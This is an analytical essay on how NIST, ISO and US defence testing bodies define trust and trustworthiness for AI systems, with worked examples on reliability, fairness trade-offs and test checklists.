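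NIST also made a change that matters more for the difference between trust and trustworthiness. In 2013 it described trustworthy systems as "capable of being trusted" to operate within defined levels of risk. That phrase is preserved in *TRUSTWORTHINESS*, the security company Tenable's copy of one of the controls. In the 2020 edition, a trustworthy system "is believed to operate" within those levels. Taken literally, the newer wording describes perceived trustworthiness, because it refers to someone's belief about the system rather than a capability of the system. NIST presumably meant a belief based on evidence, but the sentence doesn't include that condition.

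NIST's 2013 catalogue was clearer about trust. Its section on *assurance and trustworthiness* called trust in a whole system "an inherently subjective determination" and equated trustworthiness with a sufficient basis for trust. It added that trusted components do not automatically make a trusted system, because trust in the whole system depends on how the components and people interact.

The narrow definition omits correct output, although the National Research Council put correctness first in its 1999 list and NIST itself elsewhere includes reliability and safety in trustworthiness, along with privacy, resilience and security. The omission does little harm for a payroll database if other tests check its arithmetic, but it matters much more for a learned classifier, where wrong output is one of the main dangers.

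### The seven characteristics

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) does not define trustworthiness in one sentence. NIST comes closest when it writes that trustworthy systems "often need to be responsive to a multiplicity of criteria" that interested parties value. This resembles the ISO definition but omits the requirement that the result be verifiable. NIST then names seven characteristics of trustworthy systems.

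| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | ISO source |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid and reliable** | Valid: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements for a specific use. Reliable: it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | ISO 9000:2015 for validation; ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 for reliability |
| **Safe** | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |
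| **Secure and resilient** | Secure: it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Resilient: it withstands unexpected events and changes, or degrades safely | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, adapted, for resilience; none for security |
| **Accountable and transparent** | Transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs. NIST gives no separate definition of accountability, but writes that it presupposes transparency | None |
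| **Explainable and interpretable** | Explainable: somebody can represent the mechanisms by which it works. Interpretable: its output has a clear meaning in light of its purpose | None |
| **Privacy-enhanced** | Its design reflects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control, which help to protect autonomy, identity and dignity | None; NIST refers to its own Privacy Framework |
| **Fair, with harmful bias managed** | Its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination, out of concern for equality and equity | None; NIST refers to its own publication on bias, SP 1270 |

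Only three of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthiness have any ISO source. NIST wrongly attributes its definition of reliability to "the same standard" as validation, then names a different one. It also takes its definitions of accuracy (how close results are to the true values) and robustness (how well performance holds up in varied circumstances) from TS 5723, and treats both as contributing to validity. But NIST did not adopt TS 5723's definition of trustworthiness.

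The 2023 framework includes the 2018 security definition, but only as half of one characteristic. An organisation that moves from the definition to the framework must therefore answer many more questions about the same system.

Some of the definitions are much easier to turn into a test plan than others. To test reliability, a tester needs a required level of performance, a period and a set of conditions, and the definition mentions all three. Privacy is described in terms of norms that safeguard dignity and autonomy, so the tester has to work out what to measure. The definitions also differ in the conditions they cover. The definition of safety applies "under defined conditions", so it may not cover a desert-trained vehicle aid flown over snow. NIST's account of robustness covers that case because it includes minimising harm in unexpected settings.

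NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. For the vehicle aid, a log might record which version processed an image and which boxes it drew. An explanation might cover how the model turns patterns of pixels into a score, and an interpretation for the analyst might be that one box marks a probable truck because of its outline and shadow.

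### The base, the trade-offs and the weakest characteristic

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. The aid must therefore do its intended job before good security or clear explanations can make it trustworthy. NIST similarly describes a system that is inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent as undesirable.

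In the same diagram, "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but adds that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has these faults. A system must therefore be valid to be trustworthy, whereas transparency is closer to a condition for knowing whether it is.

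The characteristics can conflict. NIST mentions that interpretability may have to be traded off against privacy or predictive accuracy. Privacy-enhancing techniques can also reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST recommends considering the context, deciding in a transparent and justifiable way, and accepting that measuring a trade-off doesn't resolve it.

Suppose one version of the vehicle aid finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in daylight but gives no reasons, while another finds 90 and highlights the pixels behind each box. On a day with 400 vehicles, the version with highlights misses 40 and the other misses 20. The highlights may help the analyst reject false boxes, but they don't help the analyst find vehicles that have no box. Testers could measure both effects, but not how many false reports must be avoided to justify missing 20 more vehicles, so someone with authority over the mission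 has to decide that. NIST's roadmap for the framework lists guidance on such trade-offs among its priorities for further work.

NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This conflicts with the weighted sum in Stanton and Jensen's draft. If the lowest score alone determined the total, both of their hypothetical systems would score zero, because each scored 0% on at least one characteristic.

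However, nobody could apply that rule mechanically. NIST says that all the characteristics rarely apply in every setting, so people must first decide which ones count. They would then need a common scale to compare them, and there is no obvious way to tell whether 95% recall is weaker than a privacy policy with two gaps. The rule is better read as a warning against averaging the characteristics.

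### What "social concept" means

In the same sentence, NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum". NIST does not explain the phrase, but the surrounding text suggests it means little more than that trustworthiness depends on people's judgements and behaviour. People choose the metrics and thresholds. Their ideas of fairness differ between cultures, and a developer may see a system's characteristics differently from the organisation that deploys it. The characteristics also depend on how people behave when they build the system, supply its data and oversee it.

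On this reading, people set the standard and affect whether the system meets it, but believing that it meets the standard doesn't make it do so. A commander's decision that the aid must find 90 vehicles in 100 is a social matter, but once everybody has agreed on the conditions and on what counts as a vehicle, whether the aid finds 90 doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

In the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST writes that managing risks will help to enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". This makes public trust a result of trustworthiness, which counts against defining trustworthiness as whatever people agree to trust.

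In its chapter on the characteristics, NIST does not always keep trust and trustworthiness separate. It says that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system", and it bases its discussion of explainability on the assumption that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of the output. Both remarks concern the user's state of mind. More information could just as well lower confidence, and should if it shows that the aid fails under trees. Trustworthiness also depends on people and organisations, which raises a separate doubt about whether it is a property of the system alone.

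### The glossary and "the NIST definition"

*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes the glossary NIST built to accompany the framework. The team began in early 2022, had defined about 150 terms by May, and had about 500 to define by the autumn. Each term had room for up to five definitions, plus columns for legal meanings, synonyms, related terms and notes. In the version the paper describes, 511 terms have at least one definition, and 218 of those have two or more.

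The compilers mostly collected existing definitions instead of writing their own. They preferred NIST publications, international standards, peer-reviewed research and textbooks, but also drew on preprints, journalism, dictionaries and websites. When they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one. Their stated goal was to make people aware of the several meanings in use, "not to declare one specific meaning". NIST's *Glossary* page still offers the collection as a beta spreadsheet and gives no date for the planned final release.

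The glossary gives more than one definition for some terms. This makes it useful to a statistician who wants to know what a psychologist means by a word, but a poor authority for any single meaning, because two people can accurately cite NIST for different definitions of the same term. Pomales and Charnetzki, for example, cite the glossary for the definition of security that includes privacy, on the same slide as the framework's diagram of the seven characteristics.

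NIST's computer-security glossary also gives more than one definition of "trust". One is "a belief that an entity meets certain expectations", which fits ordinary usage. Another, from SP 800-152, makes trust a characteristic of the entity itself, indicating its ability to perform functions "correctly, fairly and impartially", which most writers would call trustworthiness. A contractor who promised to demonstrate trust "as NIST defines it" could therefore be promising to survey users or to test the system.

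People can agree on a list of characteristics and still mean different things by them. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares NIST's terms with the way researchers use them. Researchers were evenly split between using "bias" to mean a component of an algorithm and using it to mean unfair discrimination. CSET also found that many publications on explainability, transparency and related terms were about developing systems that a user can trust, which is not quite the same as developing systems that deserve trust.

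NIST has also worked with Europe on common terms, and the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defined 65 of them. The safest course for anyone writing a contract or test report is to name the document, its date and the exact definition, because "NIST" alone does not identify a specific definition.

### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from January 2023, is still current. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's page for the framework describes version 1.0 as "being revised", but NIST has not yet published the revision, and the list of seven characteristics has not changed.

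The instruction may have little effect on that list. NIST's chapter on the characteristics does not mention misinformation or climate change. Fairness is the most likely to be affected, because NIST describes it as including concerns for "equality and equity". An editor searching for forbidden words might also flag a sentence that recommends more "diversity of input from interested parties".

NIST could remove the word "equity" and keep the fairness characteristic. NIST distinguishes systemic, human-cognitive, and computational and statistical bias, and says the computational and statistical kind often comes from unrepresentative samples. A vehicle aid trained on desert data would have this kind of bias, and testers would need to look for it whatever the characteristic was called.

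NIST has continued to build on the 2023 text through profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. It released one for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced another for critical infrastructure, such as industrial plants and utilities. It said the profile would address the trustworthiness characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF", so NIST was still planning new guidance around the existing list nine months after the Action Plan. The profile is also intended to harmonise definitions between AI, critical infrastructure and related fields.

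NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the version of 30 September 2026 still lists the framework under its old name. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning, with comments due by 18 December. The announcement refers to "SI systems" throughout. If the revised framework also uses the new term, readers may have to work out whether its definition of "trustworthy SI" differs from the 2023 one in anything but name.

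## Whether trustworthiness belongs to the system alone

NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept, and ISO and IEC define it by people's expectations. Most writers on AI nevertheless treat it as a property of the system. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophy and psychology agree on this, provided one sets perceived trustworthiness aside. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) likewise treats trustworthiness as a system property. Written out, the usual view is an argument:

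1. A system's trustworthiness consists of characteristics such as reliability, safety, security, explainability and fairness.
2. Each of these characteristics belongs to the system alone.
3. Trust is a state of a person.
4. Therefore, a change in people's trust cannot by itself change how trustworthy a system is.

The doubtful step is the claim that each characteristic belongs to the system alone. One way to test it is to imagine two exact copies of the vehicle-marking aid in different places. Anything that belongs to the aid alone, such as its number of parameters, must be the same in both copies. If the copies can differ in a characteristic, that characteristic also depends on something outside the aid.

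### Five characteristics

Suppose two brigades use identical copies of an aid that finds vehicles, one in open desert and the other in a forest. The desert copy finds 95 of every 100 vehicles and the forest copy finds 60, so only the first brigade calls its aid reliable. ISO/IEC TS 5723 allows for this difference by defining reliability "under given conditions", which include the environment, the mode of operation and the maintenance. Under the same conditions the two copies are equally reliable, because the desert copy would also find only 60 in the forest.

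Safety depends on the use. An analyst loses a few seconds if the aid draws a false box around a tractor, but the same error may kill the driver if somebody connects an identical copy to a weapon that fires at every box. Safety also depends on what designers assume about the world. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) illustrate this with the landing of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in 1993. The aircraft's software would not activate the thrust reversers unless the wheels were turning above a certain speed, which it treated as a sign that the plane was on the ground. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway, and the plane overran it. Two people died and 56 were injured. Testing the software against its specification could not have exposed the mistake if the specification contained the same assumption.

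An older standard defined safety as an "expectation" that a system will not endanger anyone under defined conditions. When ISO and IEC adopted the definition for TS 5723, they replaced "expectation" with "property of a system". The change suggests that they saw safety as belonging to the system, but they kept the reference to defined conditions.

Security depends on the attacker. Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, give the example of DES, an encryption method from the 1970s. The amount of calculation needed to find a DES key has hardly changed since then, but the time it takes for the same money has fallen from years to minutes. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. An attacker who tries a million keys a second needs about 2,300 years to try them all, while one who tries a hundred trillion a second needs 12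 minutes. The cipher is the same in both cases, and neither time depends on how secure its users think it is.

Explainability depends on the audience. A map of the pixels that most affected a score might show the developer why the aid marked a haystack, but mean nothing to the analyst. Tate points out that the explanation that best helps an operator rely on a system appropriately is generally not the one that best supports a regulator's decision. According to Razin and Alexander, operators need to know what a system is for and when to expect it to work, but knowing exactly how it works matters less.

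Explainability is closer to a state of mind than the other characteristics are, because an explanation succeeds only if somebody understands it. But people can understand a system without thinking well of it, and can think they understand it when they don't. Razin and Alexander cite research in which the appearance of transparency was enough to raise users' trust, even if the transparency was fake. Testers should therefore do more than ask analysts whether the aid seems clear. They could also ask analysts to predict which of 20 new images the aid will get wrong, and then check the predictions.

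Fairness is the hardest of the five because people must first choose what to measure. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) put fairness among the principles that "cannot be measured consistently across domains" because they depend on context. Razin and Alexander add that many types of fairness are mathematically incompatible.

Suppose a tool reads the eye scans of applicants for pilot training and flags those who seem to have a disqualifying defect. Anyone it flags loses their place on the next course while doctors examine them. The defect is present in 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B. The developer offers two versions of the tool.

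| | Version 1, group A | Version 1, group B | Version 2, group A | Version 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the defect whom it flags | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Healthy applicants whom it flags | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate among the healthy | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

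With version 1, a flag means the same thing in both groups: four times in five, the applicant has the defect. But a healthy applicant in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to lose a place for nothing. Version 2 gives all healthy applicants the same risk, but its flags are now wrong a third of the time in group B and only a ninth of the time in group A. A better-tuned version cannot escape the choice, because the measures are linked. If b is the share of a group that has the defect, then

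false-alarm rate = recall × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

If recall and precision are equal across the groups but b is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, as long as the tool finds some defects and raises some false alarms. The figures in the table describe the tools and the applicants. Whether version 1 is fairer than version 2 depends on which kind of equality matters more, and that cannot be determined by examining the tool or the applicants' eyes. Razin and Alexander note that the public, commanders or operators may find the measure prescribed by a law or policy unacceptable.

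The argument therefore fails as written, because none of the five characteristics belongs to the system alone the way its number of parameters does. Each also depends on something outside the system: a forest, a weapon, a codebreaker's budget, an analyst's training, or a mix of applicants together with a choice of measure. But none of them depends on anyone's opinion of whether the system deserves trust.

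### Falling expectations

The ISO definition is a more direct problem for the conclusion. In January, a brigade expects the aid to find 90 of every 100 vehicles under trees. Testers run it on forest images containing 1,000 vehicles, and it finds 600. By June, after months of missed trucks, the brigade expects it to find only 50 of every 100. The testers rerun the same version on the same images, and it again finds 600.

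If trustworthiness is a verifiable ability to meet stakeholders' expectations, the aid was untrustworthy in January and is trustworthy in June because people now expect less of it, even though its code has not changed. A rival product that found 85 in 100 might raise the brigade's expectations again, and the aid would then stop being trustworthy, also without any change to its code.

One reply is to accept this result and report two figures. Fettweis and colleagues argue that a level of trustworthiness is always relative to some user's expectation, just as a car that was fast in the 1930s may be slow by today's standards. They suggest an "absolute" value that stays constant over time, for comparing systems, and a "relative" value that reflects present circumstances. For the aid, the absolute value would be 60 in 100 in both months. This is honest as long as the two figures are reported together,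 but a supplier would have an incentive to advertise only the more flattering one.

Another reply is that an "expectation" can be either a prediction or an entitlement. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably predict that he will do it tomorrow, but they have no right to demand it. The brigade's prediction has fallen from 90 to 50, but what it is entitled to demand may not have changed. If the ISO definition refers to entitlements, the aid fails in both months. This is the more sensible reading, though TS 5723 doesn't specify it, and somebody still has to establish what the brigade is entitled to.

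A contract can do that. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats trustworthiness as the capability to uphold commitments fixed beforehand, an idea he takes from Jacovi and colleagues. In his toy example, the only commitment is to keep accuracy above 90%, and the level of trustworthiness τ at time t is

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9
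- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9
- τ(t) = 0 if accuracy is below 0.7.

If the aid's detection rate counts as its accuracy, then its accuracy under trees is 0 in both January and June, regardless of what the brigade has come to expect.

The brigade could rewrite the contract to require only 50%. Ferrario also holds that two AI systems are the same system only if they share a function and a set of commitments and have compatible levels of trustworthiness. Read strictly, this avoids the paradox only by treating the aid under the new contract as a new system, even though every parameter stayed the same. It seems simpler to say that the aid is as good as it was and that the brigade has lowered its standard. Lowering it may be reasonable if analysts now use the boxes only to decide where to look first, but the aid would then be fit for an easier job without being any fitter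 for the old one.

### Tate's three conditions

Tate's definition brings people in more openly. According to Tate, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. When the humans it is meant to work with use it, they dependably employ it correctly.

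Tate includes the last condition because designers can build a system that would work well if people could use it as intended, but they can't. One example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a task they otherwise have no part in, so the car cannot be trustworthy, however good its software is. Laboratory tests may miss such a problem. Tate cites the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment, as a proposed explanation for why the medical-imaging aids helped physicians only in experiments.

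This condition makes trustworthiness depend partly on trust. Suppose two units have identical copies of the aid and identical training. In one, the analysts rely on the aid's boxes over open ground and search by eye under trees, which is the correct way to use it. In the other, a rumour has convinced everybody that the aid is useless, so they switch it off. By Tate's definition, the aid is less trustworthy in the second unit, even though the only difference is what the analysts think of it. The definition makes it almost impossible for a system to be trustworthy when none of its intended users trust it, although that seems like an ordinary possibility. A single analyst could still distrust a trustworthy aid.

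The conditions about performance apply only "when employed correctly", so testers can establish whether the aid meets them before considering how the intended analysts use it. The test results show which way of using the aid is correct, and testers can then check whether the analysts use it that way. Analysts should therefore match their trust to how well the aid performs when used correctly. This avoids the circularity of asking them to match their trust to a trustworthiness that depends on that same trust. The official who authorises the aid needs to know both how well it performs when used correctly and how the analysts are likely to use it.

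Razin and Alexander adopt Tate's definition but require only that the intended operators be *able* to deploy the system correctly, whereas Tate requires that they dependably do so. An aid that every analyst could use properly, but that most use carelessly by the end of a night shift, would meet their condition but not Tate's. Tate's wording is better for deciding whether to field a system, because careless use also causes missed vehicles.

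### Trustworthiness as a disposition

Sugar dissolves in water but not in petrol, so its solubility depends on the liquid as well as the sugar. Solubility is still a property of the sugar, and even a lump that never gets wet is soluble. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, meaning what a thing would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise.

Trustworthiness can be understood in the same way. "The aid is trustworthy" is then short for a longer statement, in which

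T(s, u, e, g)

is the degree to which system s would serve use u well and without undue harm if group g used it in setting e. For the aid, T is high if u is marking vehicles, e is open ground in daylight, and g is a group of trained analysts. It is much lower if e is a forest, or if g is a group of recruits who accept every box. ISO/IEC TS 5723 already defines usability in this form, as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context. That definition also includes the users' satisfaction, which is an attitude, and a definition of trustworthiness should leave that out.

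This repairs the argument. Two copies of the aid now have the same trustworthiness, because the desert copy is also disposed to miss vehicles in a forest. Expectations are not among the four terms, so lowering them does not make the aid more trustworthy. This also explains how Razin and Alexander can call trustworthiness a property of a system and yet "context-relative and dynamic". They mention the trusting person's goals, the operating environment, the constraints and the level of risk, which fit under u and e.

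The term g brings in people, and may bring in their opinions too. If analysts who think badly of the aid switch it off, it would not serve that group well. But their opinion matters only because of what it leads them to do. Similarly, a bank can pay its depositors unless they all believe it can't and rush to withdraw their money. Their beliefs affect the bank's soundness, but each depositor can still be wrong about it. Likewise, every analyst in a unit might admire the aid even though the unit reports fewer vehicles with it than without it.

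A supplier can abuse this account by choosing the use, setting and users after seeing the test results, since it can always find some narrow task, easy setting and expert crew for which a system is trustworthy. The official must therefore name all three before the tests, and the named users must be the people who will get the system. A test in which the developer's own engineers operate the system provides little evidence that it is trustworthy when a tired analyst uses it.

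### The view that the two cannot be separated

Kang and Shaw would reject this repair. They hold that a system's trustworthiness depends partly on how its users see it, so the same system may deserve trust in one context but not in another. The variation is real, but it isn't evidence that perception is responsible, because a property can vary with context for other reasons. Sugar, for example, dissolves in some liquids and not in others, regardless of what anyone perceives.

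Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) make the case more fully in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They deny that a system becomes trustworthy by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards, and call trustworthiness "a relation that people do or experience". They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which somebody becomes a person through relationships with others. They argue that people trust a whole arrangement of institutions, professionals and ways of holding somebody accountable, rather than an AI system by itself. A community that has suffered surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system that complies with every principle it is assessed against.

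They are right that a compliant system can be unworthy of trust, but their example counts against the claim that trustworthiness is something people experience. If distrust can be a rational response to how an institution has behaved, then some fact about the institution makes that distrust correct. And if the experience itself were trustworthiness, a company could make a system trustworthy by deceiving its users well enough. Kelp and Simion describe the opposite case, in which a prankster surrounds a perfectly trustworthy person with false evidence, so that nobody can reasonably trust that person. Both cases make sense only if trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

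The remaining point concerns where to draw the boundary of the system. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. In T, s would then consist of the aid, the office that updates it and the officer who hears complaints about it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every part of it is reliable or well-meaning. This is a good reason to assess the whole network as well as its parts, but it does not undermine the distinction between trust and trustworthiness.

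### Accounts based on function and obligation

The dispositional account covers what the aid would do but sets no standard for how well it ought to do it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, try to supply one by defining trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that AI systems get their obligations from their functions, much as a heart ought to pump blood because that is its function. Their definition does not require a system to have goodwill or character, so it avoids the dispute about whether anybody can trust a machine.

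An artefact's design function is what its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function is the useful effect that explains why artefacts of its kind continue to exist, such as cutting for knives. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system designed to crash whenever it encounters a common tumour. The system does what its designers specified, but diagnostic systems exist because they recognise tumours, so it fails its etiological obligation, which takes priority. This account also gives a rationale for lists of characteristics such as explainability. A credit-scoring system ought to be explainable to applicants, who need to know how to improve their scores, whereas a diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, few of whom could follow the explanation.

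The philosopher J. Adam Carter objected that YouTube's recommender system might fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories, and would then count as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone who promptly carries out a killing for the boss is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, but not how trustworthy it is. The reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" a much weaker recommendation than most officials would take it to be. The viewer and the company want different things from the recommender, and calling it trustworthy doesn't specify whose purpose it serves.

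A new kind of military system has no history of useful service, so it has no etiological function to correct a bad design. Its obligations can then come only from its designers' intentions, which failed in the example of the diagnostic system. Someone outside the design team therefore has to set the standard, for example by requiring the aid to find 90 of every 100 vehicles under trees when ordinary analysts use it.

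## How American defence testers use NIST's definitions

Designers' intentions are a poor standard for a new military system, so some advisers to American defence testers have turned to NIST for another. In their September 2025 briefing for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki wrote that people often confuse or misquote "trust" and "trustworthiness", and that the department "now follows" NIST's definitions of both. Testers who accepted this claim without checking it would base their requirements and test plans on those definitions.

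### The evidence for adoption

The briefing defines trust as "the system status in the mind of human beings", based on their perception and experience of the system. This part of the definition describes perceived trustworthiness. The rest repeats Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude almost word for word. To define trustworthiness, Pomales and Charnetzki quote the sentence NIST wrote for security engineers in 2018, about how far people can expect an information system to "preserve the confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its information.

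The two MITRE specialists credit both definitions to NIST's AI glossary, whose compilers collected competing definitions and declined to choose between them. They cite no directive, instruction or manual in which the department adopts either one. Their statement is therefore much better evidence of how they understood the department's practice than of a rule that binds a programme office.

The Department of Defense comes closest to formally adopting NIST's definitions in cybersecurity. According to its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), a memorandum of October 2023 adopted the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, together with a companion document for national security systems. The guide also applies the authorisation process in SP 800-37 Rev. 2, the source of the quoted definition about confidentiality, integrity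 and availability, to AI systems. A security officer who clears the vehicle-marking aid for a military network is therefore following the document that contains that definition, which may be what Pomales and Charnetzki had in mind. But adopting NIST's safeguards does not commit the department to NIST's definition of trustworthiness for every other purpose. The guide sets no expectations for how well an AI system performs, and refers readers to other documents for those.

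The developmental testers' guidebook, which the Department of Defense published seven months before the briefing, gives the claim little support. Its glossary defines neither trust nor trustworthiness. It recommends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but as a method for testers to map a system's risks, measure them and help managers reduce them. None of the seven entries in the guidebook's table of key policies on responsible AI comes from NIST.

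The guidebook and NIST's framework often define the same word differently. NIST defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for a specific use, while the guidebook defines it as determining how accurately a model or simulation represents the real world, from the perspective of its intended use.

The two definitions of robustness can rank systems in opposite orders. NIST defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, while the guidebook defines it as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs or mission. Suppose a commander cannot accept an aid that finds fewer than 58 of every 100 vehicles. One aid finds 95 in clear air and 60 in dust, and another finds 55 in both. By NIST's definition the second aid is more robust, because its performance doesn't drop in dust. By the guidebook's definition, only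 the first is robust.

### Secure data and missed vehicles

Pomales and Charnetzki put the security definition on the same slide as NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The diagram has "valid and reliable" at its base, but the definition does not cover whether the system does its job.

Suppose testers run the vehicle aid on images of a dusty road with 100 vehicles on it. The aid draws 100 boxes, of which 35 contain vehicles and 65 contain rocks, shadows or swirls of dust, so its recall and precision are both 35%. Under the quoted definition, it is still as trustworthy as a system can be if its data are perfectly secure and private. An aid that found 95 of the vehicles but sent its images over an unencrypted link would be less trustworthy by that definition, although most commanders would probably choose it and fix the link.

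Some wrong boxes could be failures of integrity. If an enemy had tampered with the training images so that the aid learned to ignore vehicles in dust, the same 65 misses would result from a security failure, and the cybersecurity guide warns about such attacks. But an aid can also produce wrong boxes when nobody has tampered with it. Misses caused by dust in the picture would not count as a security failure, although dust that got into the computer and stopped it would count against the aid's availability.

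The cybersecurity guide describes the relationship between the two NIST texts more accurately. It says the AI framework directs readers to SP 800-37 for help making systems secure and resilient, which is one of the seven characteristics. Pomales and Charnetzki may have used the older sentence because the framework has no one-sentence definition and they needed something short for a slide.

The substitution does the most damage when testers use the two quoted definitions together. The definition of trust concerns whether the system will help people achieve their goals, while the definition of trustworthiness concerns whether it protects data. An analyst who matched their trust in the aid to its trustworthiness, defined this way, would expect it to find vehicles because its encryption was good.

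The briefing's definition would also distort an assurance case. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) quotes the developmental testing office as saying that an assurance case must show that a system is "sufficiently trustworthy" in a specific range of operational contexts. If "trustworthy" had the briefing's definition, a contractor could complete the argument by showing that the data were safe in each of those contexts. The testing office would probably reject that argument, but the definition would give it no grounds for doing so.

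### What the checklists measure

Pomales and Charnetzki base their proposed "trustworthiness metric" on the choices and activities that go into building a system, not on the security definition. The head of the test team fills in a set of checklists with the programme manager and other experts. They can do this several times during development, but must finish the last round before the team settles its test strategy.

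One 14-item checklist covers derived requirements, the detailed requirements that a programme office works out from the general ones. For example, the requirements should reflect the involvement of the people who will use the AI, identify likely biases in the data, provide for logs of the model's performance, and specify what the system does when conditions go beyond the model's safe limits. Other items concern cybersecurity, privacy and how users can report problems.

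The advice for testers depends on each answer. If the developer has defined the hardware's limits, testers should test up to those limits. If not, they should test the hardware until it fails. If the developer has documented how to replace the model with a retrained one, an AI specialist should examine the procedure. If not, the testers should ask to see somebody retrain and redeploy the model during live testing.

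The checklist is a sensible way to decide what to examine, because a tester new to machine learning might not think to ask about retraining, and asking early leaves time to fix problems. But none of its 14 items requires a performance result. If one contractor satisfies all 14 and builds an aid that finds 60 of every 100 vehicles in dust, while another satisfies five and builds an aid that finds 85, the first does better on the checklist. Several items are met as long as the requirements "specify" something, and a contractor can specify a warning for dusty conditions without building one that works.

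The checklist is therefore evidence about how people built the system, and that evidence bears on trustworthiness. If the contractor plans for conditions beyond the model's limits, the finished aid may warn the analyst about dust so that she can search by eye. For conditions that nobody has tested, a record of careful development may be some of the best evidence available. The department's guidebook likewise says that testers must examine the processes that produced a system's models as well as assess the system's capabilities.

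A developer with a perfect checklist could still produce a system that fails on images it has never seen, so direct evidence about performance has to come from elsewhere. Some of it is provided for in the operational testers' 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, which Courtney quotes as requiring the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

The metric's name could mislead people who see only the result. A programme manager could report "high trustworthiness" months before the main tests, and an official might take it as a finding about the aid. Pomales and Charnetzki present the output as recommendations for testers and want pilot projects to validate these further. A useful pilot would record the checklist answers for a few dozen programmes and compare them with later test results. If programmes with better answers performed no better, the checklists might still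 be useful for planning tests, but there would be little reason to think they measure trustworthiness.

### Other definitions inside the Pentagon

The guidebook's glossary doesn't define trust, but a chapter on CDAO's testing frameworks reports that the office defines it as the belief that people can depend on an AI-enabled capability "in any situation", particularly when they are vulnerable or uncertain. Taken literally, this means that no well-informed user trusts a system built on machine learning, because any such system will almost certainly be undependable in some situations. For example, an analyst who knows that the aid works on open ground but fails in dust doesn't trust it under this definition.

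CDAO almost certainly didn't mean that trust must be the same in all operational conditions, because it also wants testers to measure trust across those conditions and compare it with performance. Measuring it that way would be pointless if trust couldn't vary. The wording "in a given situation" would fix the sentence.

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), which coordinates the department's work on software and hardware assurance, has a more elaborate scheme. It defines trust as a belief about how another party will act, in a relationship where each acts for the other's benefit. It divides trust into trustworthiness, "the measure of deserving/receiving trust", and "trustwillingness", a word JFAC seems to have coined for the measure of giving it. Trust is calibrated when one party's trustwillingness aligns with the other's trustworthiness, "and vice versa".

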